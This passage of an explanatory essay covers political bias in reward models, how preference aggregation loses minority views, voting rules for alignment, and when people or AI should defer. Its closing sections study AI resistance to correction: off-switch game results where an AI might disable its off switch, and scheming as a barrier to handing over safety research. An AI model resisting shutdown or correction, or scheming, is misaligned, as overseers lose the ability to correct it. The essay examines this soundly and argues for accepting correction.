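The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. With a persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew that persona, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. It isn't clear why personas helped, since knowing a judge's age or politics doesn't reveal whether a claim is true. Personas also didn't make GPT-4o's verdicts after debates more like people's. It matched the human verdict 66.1% of the time with a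 persona and 67.9% without one. The higher accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a simulated panel can replace the people it imitates.

### Reward models trained on facts

A developer might hope to avoid political bias by training a reward model only to prefer true statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried this with three sizes of the open language model Pythia. They trained each size separately on each of four sets of true and false statements, using no human preference data. The resulting 12 kinds of reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

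The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and the lean usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, but their training data and methods also differed.

The choice of training data could explain the lean if the supposedly neutral facts included political ones. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed that content. Subtler selection is still possible, because somebody chose which facts and falsehoods to include.

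The models might also have learned patterns in wording that are unrelated to truth. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could penalise the word without learning anything about truth. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that looked only at sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, a set of everyday facts written by AI. Simple wording patterns therefore explain at most part of the result.

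Another possibility is that the facts favour one side on some items. A statement that denies human-caused warming should score lower for truth, and that isn't bias. But the results by topic don't fit this explanation well. When the published effects are combined, the truth-trained models favoured left-leaning statements by about 0.07 points on climate change and 0.23 on labour unions, but favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty by 0.15. It is hard to see why the facts would favour the left more on unions than on climate change.

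The lean may also have existed before the reward models were trained, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and larger models may pick up more political associations from it. However, Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models tended to lean right before fine-tuning and left afterwards. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean to alignment itself. The lean could also come from the test, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more plausible.

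Nobody has settled which explanation is right. But because the models trained for truthfulness leaned left without ever seeing human preference data, a left lean in a reward model doesn't prove that its judges were left-leaning.

### How people rate the models' slant

In the largest study of perceived slant, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

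The agreement between parties matters because Democrats had little reason to complain about answers that favoured their own side. But both parties were still reporting perceived slant, and a correct answer to a factual question can look slanted to people who reject it. This matters less here because the study mostly covered trade-offs between values, which facts alone cannot settle.

In June 2026, The Washington Post ran a test based on the same research. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. Wulfsohn (2026) reported in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* that 80% of its answers were left-leaning. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as an alternative to liberal chatbots,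 also cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

A Swedish study reached a different result for some of the same companies' models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts, and only Grok stood out clearly, on migration, crime and gender. The studies used different tasks and probably different versions of the models. The political centre also differs between countries, so an answer that seems moderate in Stockholm may seem left-wing in Texas.

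A model's political slant can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. An equivalent introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%.

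Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's measured slant partly reflects its guess about the user. When they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even without an introduction. Some of the shift may instead come from ambiguous wording, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. In either case, people from opposite parties could each find a model fair because it had told them what they wanted to hear.

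### Equal treatment, balance or approval

Developers, researchers and the US government have proposed standards of neutrality, but they define it differently. The table compares OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Stray, Yang and colleagues' *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), and the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

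| Standard | What counts as neutral | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model covers legitimate views fairly, offers no political opinions of its own, and neither dismisses nor inflames the user's views | GPT-5, using OpenAI's criteria |
| Anthropic | Requests from opposite sides get equally good help | Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Anthropic's criteria |
| Stray and colleagues | Both sides approve of the answer as equally and as highly as possible | 7,434 Americans |
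| Executive order | Developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless users ask for them or can readily see them | Federal agencies, largely from developers' documents |

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and an older reasoning model, o3, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations aren't about politics.

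OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. This rule avoids false balance on settled facts, but the grader must first decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and that may be what the two sides dispute.

Anthropic instead measures even-handedness by comparing a model's answers to paired requests, such as one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Democrats' policy. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model can score well without giving both sides in every answer. Even Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses.

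Equal treatment suits requests to argue for a position, but it can fail on factual questions. The grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, which an honest answer can't always provide. Anthropic also tells Claude to stay factually accurate, which can conflict with equal treatment.

The AI graders agreed with one another on even-handedness more than 90% of the time, while human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar test. The higher agreement doesn't show that the AI graders were more accurate. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them didn't engage with the request.

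Stray and colleagues judge whether an AI answer is neutral by how much people on each side of the issue approve of it. Participants gave their own position on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated AI answers without knowing which model had written them. An answer counts as neutral if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and the two sides' approval is as close as possible.

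The second condition is not enough by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok's default answers averaged 0.60 with the more conservative side and 0.61 with the more liberal side, but there were large swings between issues. GPT-5.4's default answers averaged 0.60 with the conservative side and 0.72 with the liberal side. When the researchers told it to give each side one paragraph, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. The instruction almost removed GPT's lean, and both sides liked the resulting answers better than Grok's.

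People rated balanced answers less than 10% lower, on average, than answers written entirely from their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

Approval is a reasonable standard for questions of value, where the aim is for people who disagree to trust the same source. It can be a poor standard for questions of fact, because people may prefer a vague answer to a true one that angers their side. Stray and colleagues therefore chose policy questions driven by values and excluded purely factual ones, such as whether climate change is happening. But their issues include the minimum wage, and both sides could approve of an answer that gets the likely job losses wrong. The researchers expect that having to satisfy both sides will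 encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this.

No measure can make an answer neutral in every sense. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that even staying out of a dispute can favour one side, so developers can only approximate neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic both track refusals partly for this reason, since a model that refuses to discuss immigration at all treats both sides equally but helps neither.

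### The executive order

President Trump's July 2025 order applies only to language models that the federal government buys. It requires them to be truthful on factual questions and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a factual error regardless of one's politics.

The order is harder to apply to questions that mix facts and values. It classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is a factual question, but what to call any difference and what to do about it depend partly on values. An agency could penalise a correct answer if it treated the whole subject as ideology, or miss a partisan answer if it treated the whole subject as fact.

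The order also forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements. No one intended the lean that Fulay and colleagues found, so a developer could follow that rule and still sell a model that most users consider slanted.

In its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into new contracts and update their procurement policies by March 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on doing so. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts. The guidance sets no passing score and names no required test, so an agency that relies on those results also relies on the vendor's definition of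 neutrality.

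## What is lost when disagreeing judgements are combined?

Judges with different values may all judge carefully, but a standard reward model still gives each answer a single score. Suppose 60 judges slightly prefer answer A and would each gain 1 from getting it instead of B. Another 40 strongly prefer B and would each gain 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher. But the average gain favours B by

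0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4

The comparisons would look the same if the 40 judges also gained only 1 each, and then A would be better on average by 0.2. More comparisons of the same kind could not distinguish the two cases.

Maximising the average gain isn't obviously the right goal for a developer, because it assumes that one person's gain of 10 is comparable with another's gain of 1, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences. Giving each person one vote gives everyone an equal say, which is one idea of fairness. But a developer who has only comparisons can't choose between these rules, because the data don't include the size of each person's gain, which is needed to calculate the average.

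### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on judgements with "hidden context" ranks answers by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the judge's income, reading of the instructions or lapse of attention. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of winning a comparison across all alternatives and judges. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

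Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with three or more it can favour a compromise that few people like much. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups who value summaries of different lengths as follows.

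| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If people always choose the summary they value more, the medium summary beats each of the others two thirds of the time. It therefore has the highest Borda count, even though its average value is the lowest.

The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

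Pooling works well for some hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Random errors can meet that condition, but disagreements about values often don't, because they affect some answers much more than others.

### What majority labels leave out

HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each of which three crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found disagreement on nearly half of the training posts. On 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three annotators objected to the post but disagreed about whether it was hateful or merely offensive. If two of them chose "hateful", that becomes the post's label, and a model trained on that label gets no information about the third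 annotator's disagreement.

A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Some drop was inevitable, since a single annotator could have changed the majority on most disputed posts. The model's confidence is more worrying, because it still averaged 71% when the model misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive.

Muhumuza and colleagues think the annotators disagree about what counts as hate. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about a borderline post, the highlights overlapped by at least half, so these annotators probably hadn't misread the post. But one of them could still have made a factual mistake, such as not knowing that the writer's community has reclaimed a slur they both highlighted. The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post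 are too few to separate real differences from noise.

### Stable rankings, unstable labels

A developer might not notice how much the choice of judges matters, because the overall results can stay the same. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers from six AI models. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Both groups' verdicts still ranked the six models in the same order.

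The differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and only one pair of neighbouring models was closer together than that. Jha calculates that shifts of this size would change at least one position 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six models, 86% with ten and more than 99.9% with twenty. These projections assume evenly spaced models, but they suggest that the small number of models was a major reason the ranking stayed stable.

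A stable leaderboard doesn't mean the individual comparisons are reliable, and reward models learn from those comparisons. The study also doesn't show which group was right. The experts may have noticed errors that the crowdworkers missed, or they may just have preferred a different style.

### When both answers are acceptable

A forced choice between two answers doesn't record whether the judge would have accepted both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three AI answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and in 70% of these judgements, the person accepted more than one answer. The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

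A judge who must choose between two acceptable answers either reports a slight preference or picks at random. Random picks do little harm, since they leave the scores about equal. But if 90% of judges slightly prefer answer A, its lead over answer B is as large as if B were dangerously wrong and 90% of judges had noticed. Training then steers the model away from B, even though B is acceptable.

Chua and colleagues' main result is that on 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the approval of two or more of the three judges, which they call hidden consensus. But the judges accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have passed the same test. The result shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but it is little evidence that they agreed on which ones.

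### Asking how much judges care

One remedy is to collect the missing information. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) gathered more than 25,000 judgements of how much someone would pay to replace one AI answer with a better one. Naming a price took only about 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary comparison.

Nobody had to pay the prices they named, so they could exaggerate without losing money. To make prices comparable between people, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by how much they vary. This stops someone who always names large sums from dominating, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. If the 40 judges who favour B care ten times as much about everything, rescaling would shrink their gain of 10 to the size of everyone else's gain of 1, and A would win again. Whitfill and Slocum designed the method to capture a single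 developer's preferences, not to settle disputes between judges.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The better of two versions of the new model, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, preferred the harmful answer for 13%. It recognised helpful answers about as well, at 66% compared with the ordinary model's 68%.

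Judging answers by their lowest likely score makes sense when the concern is safety, but on political questions it would give a small group of strong critics something close to a veto.

A method that keeps the full spread of judgements also keeps any slips, misjudgements and non-attitudes that contributed to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that judges disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in another dataset, HelpSteer2. They attribute most of these disagreements to vague prompts and to personal taste in matters such as length and format, and conclude that few were simple mistakes. But a judge may prefer a longer answer because she wants the detail, or because she misjudges it as better researched than it is.

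### Choosing whose judgement counts

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from the communities a post targets help to label it. They also note that these annotators would have to read a great deal of abuse aimed at people like themselves, and that it is unclear who can speak for a whole community. Another approach, jury learning, models each annotator separately and lets the developer decide how much weight each demographic group gets. This makes the choice of judges explicit, but the developer still has to justify it.

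A developer can avoid choosing one group by estimating a separate answer for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this in *NUTMEG* on simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. As the groups' opinions diverged, majority voting and Dawid-Skene became worse at recovering the minority's view, while the new method recovered most of both groups' views.

Their method doesn't treat disagreement between groups as error, but it assumes that everyone within a group would give the same label if they tried, and it treats any other label as "spam". A religious conservative who disagreed with the rest of a mostly liberal group would therefore look careless.

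Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and proposes adapting models to individual users. This works well for matters of taste, since one user can get short answers and another long ones. It is riskier for beliefs, because a model that adapts to a user can learn to repeat that user's mistakes. Users' own preferences, expressed as thumbs-up ratings, probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

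Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their current values in place or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes safety limits that apply to everyone. But someone must choose those limits for people who disagree about them. Some decisions also have to be the same for every user. For example, a platform has to decide whether to remove a post even if its users disagree about whether it is hateful.

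### Choosing a voting rule

If everyone must share one model, the developer can at least choose the voting rule deliberately. One natural requirement is that an answer should win if it beats each other answer in a pairwise majority vote. Such an answer is called a Condorcet winner, and the Borda count can fail to select it.

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. If three judges rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback as a response to this problem. The method looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In this example, the model would give each answer a third of the time, so each user would get one at random.

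*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how much average satisfaction different methods can lose. Suppose users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and each user makes one comparison. Then no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. Nash learning guarantees about that much with enough data, while RLHF can do much worse when training must keep the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

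Training can also reverse a preference that every voter shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that a reward model of limited flexibility can score B above A even when every voter prefers A. The "voters" can be principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When voters disagree about most comparisons, the reward model that best fits those disputed comparisons can get a small point wrong on which they all agree. Choosing the comparisons more evenly prevents this for the simplest reward models, under idealised conditions.

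Judges can also manipulate a voting rule. Under a Borda count, someone who likes A best and B second can help A by claiming to prefer a third answer to B.

### Talking before judging

Some disagreements arise because one judge has missed something, and they disappear when the judges talk to each other. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) uses discussion to resolve these disagreements, but cautions that its success depends on the task, who is in the group and how well they argue. Judges may also agree only because one of them gives way. In *TASTE*, the researchers' overall agreement stayed close to chance even after discussion.

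If the judges disagree even though they share the relevant facts, the developer has learned something useful about the dispute but still needs a rule for combining their verdicts.

### Deciding which disagreements are errors

Suppose 30 of 100 judges consistently call a certain kind of joke hateful, and the other 70 call it merely offensive. Majority voting treats the 30 as mistaken. The jury theorem would support this if the question had a correct answer that most judges tended to find. A method that estimates a label for each group keeps the 30 judges' view if they share a recorded background, but may otherwise discard it as noise. A method that keeps every label also keeps the labels of judges who misunderstood the joke. All three methods start from the same 100 labels, so which labels count as errors depends on each method's assumptions.

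*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests correcting disagreement on objective tasks and preserving it on subjective ones. This is a sensible start, but many tasks, such as judging an answer about the minimum wage, are both objective and subjective.

Statistical tests can narrow down why annotators disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of difficult items, annotators' lasting tendencies and momentary lapses. It also offers a way to assess whether a set of labels fits one shared truth better than a separate truth for each annotator. But an annotator who is consistently wrong can produce the same pattern of labels as one who disagrees with the others about values. In the paper's illustration, an annotator without medical expertise twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase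 the risk of fractures.

Asking an AI model for a second opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on a dataset of answer pairs that included its own training data. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. They also compared it with an earlier version that had not been trained on those pairs. Where both versions contradicted the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions matched it. The human labels may have been wrong, or the models may have shared a bias.

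A developer could learn more by giving judges the relevant facts and asking again. If the annotator reads the evidence on vitamin D and changes her label, her first label was an error. If judges still disagree about the joke after learning who told it and to whom, it becomes more likely that they differ in values. But this only works when someone already knows the facts that matter.

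## When is it reasonable to defer to judges, or to an AI trained on them?

Deferring to someone means adopting their judgement because it is theirs, without being convinced by the reasons for it. Developers defer to judges when they treat the judges' verdicts as the standard for a good answer. An AI may yield to people who want to stop or correct it. People defer to an AI trained on human verdicts when they act on its advice without checking it.

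Each of these three relations needs a different justification. A patient who follows a doctor's advice relies on the doctor to be right, whereas a driver can have good reason to stop at a police officer's signal even when sure that the road is clear.

### The accuracy condition

Suppose you and someone else disagree about a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and you only want to get it right. You should defer if the other person is more likely than you to be right, given that you disagree.

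Say a judge is right 80% of the time, you are right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent. She alone is right on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of questions, and you alone are right on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. So when you disagree, she is right in 24 out of 38 cases, or 63%. Deferring is the better policy, though you would be right in more than a third of the disagreements.

Shared mistakes change the numbers but not who should defer. Questions that you both get right or both get wrong affect your accuracies equally, so her ten-point lead must come from the questions on which you disagree. If you disagreed on only 20 questions out of 100, she would be right on 15 of those, or three quarters, and you on 5.

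These accuracies are averages, and a judge or AI that is more accurate overall can be less accurate on a recognisable kind of question, so what matters is accuracy on the kind of question at hand. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was more accurate than individual people, but a majority vote of people beat it on the sentences where it was least confident.

Without an answer key, nobody knows how accurate you or the judge are, and how often you agree doesn't show which of you is more accurate. If the question has no correct answer, you can't decide whether to defer by asking who is more accurate.

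### Judges' verdicts as the standard

On matters of taste, developers have a good reason to defer to judges, and it doesn't depend on the judges' accuracy. If users prefer short answers, short answers are better for those users. On factual questions, a verdict is only evidence, and developers should rely on it only if the judges are more accurate than the available alternatives. When developers have no reason to trust anyone's verdict on a comparison, it is sensible to leave it out of the training data.

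*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers should use human approval in an oversight system only if they audit it against independent measures of oversight quality. Otherwise, people whose judgement has deteriorated may reward AI systems that weaken it further. Such an audit can use planted errors, but it cannot show how well people judge questions that nobody can answer.

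Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow. *Claude’s Constitution*, an early Anthropic post about this approach, explains that contractors' choices between answers had previously set a model's values implicitly. Written principles are easier to examine and dispute than thousands of separate choices. But a developer who trains on them still defers to whoever wrote them and whoever, or whatever, applies them.

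### Why an AI might accept correction from fallible people

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human, but which has incomplete information about what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If the human stops every harmful action and allows every good one, waiting serves the robot's goal at least as well as either alternative.

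Real people make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot is correctly 95% sure that it is good. Acting at once is worth 9 on average. If the human misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad actions, waiting is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 10 × e = 9.5 − 10e

Waiting is then better only if she errs less than 5% of the time, so she must again meet the accuracy condition by being more accurate than the robot.

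The result changes if a bad action would be a disaster, worth −100. Acting at once is then worth 4.5, and waiting for the person's decision is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is her error rate, so waiting is better if e is below about 34%. Someone who is right only two thirds of the time can be a worthwhile check on a robot that is right 95% of the time, because wrongly stopping a good action does much less harm than allowing a disaster.

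Her decisions must still depend on whether the action is good. If bad plans look so convincing that she approves 90% of them, the same share as for good plans, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, which is less than the 4.5 from acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so it leaves out systematic errors on important and difficult questions.

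Whether an AI has reason to defer also depends on what it and the human each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a helpful AI can have a reason to disable its off switch if it has information the human lacks. Even giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to defer to the human.

In these models, whether the AI defers depends on its own estimates. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), it depends on how confident the AI is in its own decision and in the human's. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the case for deferring weakens if the AI is overconfident or has a wrong model of the human. This is a serious limitation, because training that gives an AI bad values could also make it overconfident, and it would then resist correction when people most needed to intervene.

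*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's current statement of how its model should behave, asks the model to be willing to accept correction whether or not it agrees with the argument for doing so.

| | AI accepts correction | AI resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI has good values | Little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
| AI has bad values | People can avert disasters | The result could be catastrophic |

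This argument works even if the overseers aren't very good. If there is a 1% chance that the AI has bad values, and overseers would prevent 30% of the resulting disasters, accepting correction is worthwhile when a disaster is more than 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.3) = 330 times as bad as the average loss from yielding when the AI's values are good. That is easy to believe for an AI that could cause irreversible harm, but not for a chatbot recommending a restaurant.

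In its constitution, Anthropic compares the model to a conscientious objector, who may protest and refuse to take part in abhorrent work but may not lie, sabotage or escape to avoid being stopped. The AI yields to its overseers' decision but doesn't have to adopt their belief. This is weaker than full deference and safer to train for, because an AI that adopted its overseers' beliefs could not warn them of their mistakes.

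Correcting an AI can also do harm if the people in charge have bad aims. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing AI goals that accept updates, warns that people could use these updates to make a broadly beneficial AI serve narrow private interests. Anthropic accepts that a fully correctable AI is only as good as the people who control it, and excludes anyone who has stolen the model or bypassed the company's official processes from those who may correct it. But Anthropic makes the final decisions on safety through those processes, so the safeguard still depends on a company with a commercial stake. The case for letting people pause an AI is much stronger than the case for letting them give it any new goal.

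Anthropic presents this arrangement as temporary, to be relaxed as people become able to verify an AI's values and abilities.

### Replacing one's own view or weighing another's

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two ways to use advice from an AI with a proven record. Under "preemptionism", the AI's answer replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total evidence view, which Lange favours, the answer is one strong reason among others.

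Preemptionism is appealing because of the AI's track record. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrides it in a random third of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to about 83%.

Weighing the evidence correctly avoids that loss. An AI that is right 90% of the time gives odds of nine to one for its answer, and the user's own judgement gives odds of seven to three for hers. When they disagree, the odds favour the AI by

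9 / (7/3) = 27/7

or about 3.9 to one. She should still accept its answer, but with 79% confidence instead of 90%. If she has unusually good evidence on one question and is 95% sure, the odds favour her own answer by 19 to 9.

So weighing an AI's answer against one's own judgment improves on copying it only if people can tell when they know better. They often can't, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did no better by researching GPT-4's answers than they would have by copying them. Weighing also assumes that the user has reasons the AI hasn't already considered. If the AI has already taken account of the textbook she learned from, she would count the same evidence twice.

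Lange has three main objections to replacing one's own reasons with an AI's answer. The AI may have missed something the user knows, its influence might trap people in a community with bad standards of evidence, and an opaque answer leaves the user with no reasons of their own. He thinks AI makes all three problems worse, partly because it shows no hesitation or other signs of failure. The claim that it shows no such signs is too sweeping, since Jain and colleagues' fact-checker could identify the sentences it was likely to get wrong.

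His own rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider when any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is fairly close to preemptionism, because a user with no such warning accepts the answer. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for this default trust, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. For questions without an answer key, the first condition matters most, because nobody can directly validate an AI's accuracy on them. Under the rule, users should not defer on these questions unless the AI's success on other questions is good evidence of its accuracy here.

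Even an AI known to be more accurate might not be entitled to make a decision, just as a good election forecaster has no right to appoint the winner. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that he favoured this. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. This kind of objection would hold however accurate the AI became.

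### Handing over work that nobody can check

People could not directly validate an AI in the AI safety research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt asks what it would take to hand such work over to AIs anyway. He defines deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

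Greenblatt's two main requirements for deferring to AIs are that they aren't scheming and that they are able and motivated to do good work that is very hard to check. This includes using sound judgement in fields with little or no feedback. Flawed training might still be enough, because the first AIs could improve their successors. He calls the range of starting points from which this would work the "Basin of Good Deference", and is fairly confident that something like it exists, though he doesn't know how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, he tentatively puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks above 90% with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But getting that start is the hard part, and an AI with slightly worse judgement might pass its mistakes on to later ones.

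Greenblatt suggests aiming for judgement as good as that of top human experts. He thinks they can serve as a standard even though they disagree strongly about AI safety, because several researchers with very different views would probably each do well enough, and a plan relying on human researchers would face the same disagreements. This is a good answer to someone who would rather leave the work to people, but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that the risk is low.

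Testing is difficult because people would have to judge the results, and developers might end up with an AI that approximates human judgement, including its errors. His most useful proposal is to weaken oversight on purpose and see what the AI learns. A team might train three copies of a model, using judges who have five minutes per answer for the first, an hour for the second and a day for the third, then grade all three with the best check available. If the copies do about equally well, the model has probably learned something more general than how to satisfy its judges. If the copy trained by hurried judges does much worse, an AI trained on work too hard for even the most careful judges may fail in the same way.

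Greenblatt also suggests giving an AI only what was known at an early stage of a field that people now understand well, and seeing whether it makes sensible progress. Another test would be to have it reproduce unpublished conceptual research. Trial projects could run for a fifth as long as the real ones, so length need not be the main obstacle.

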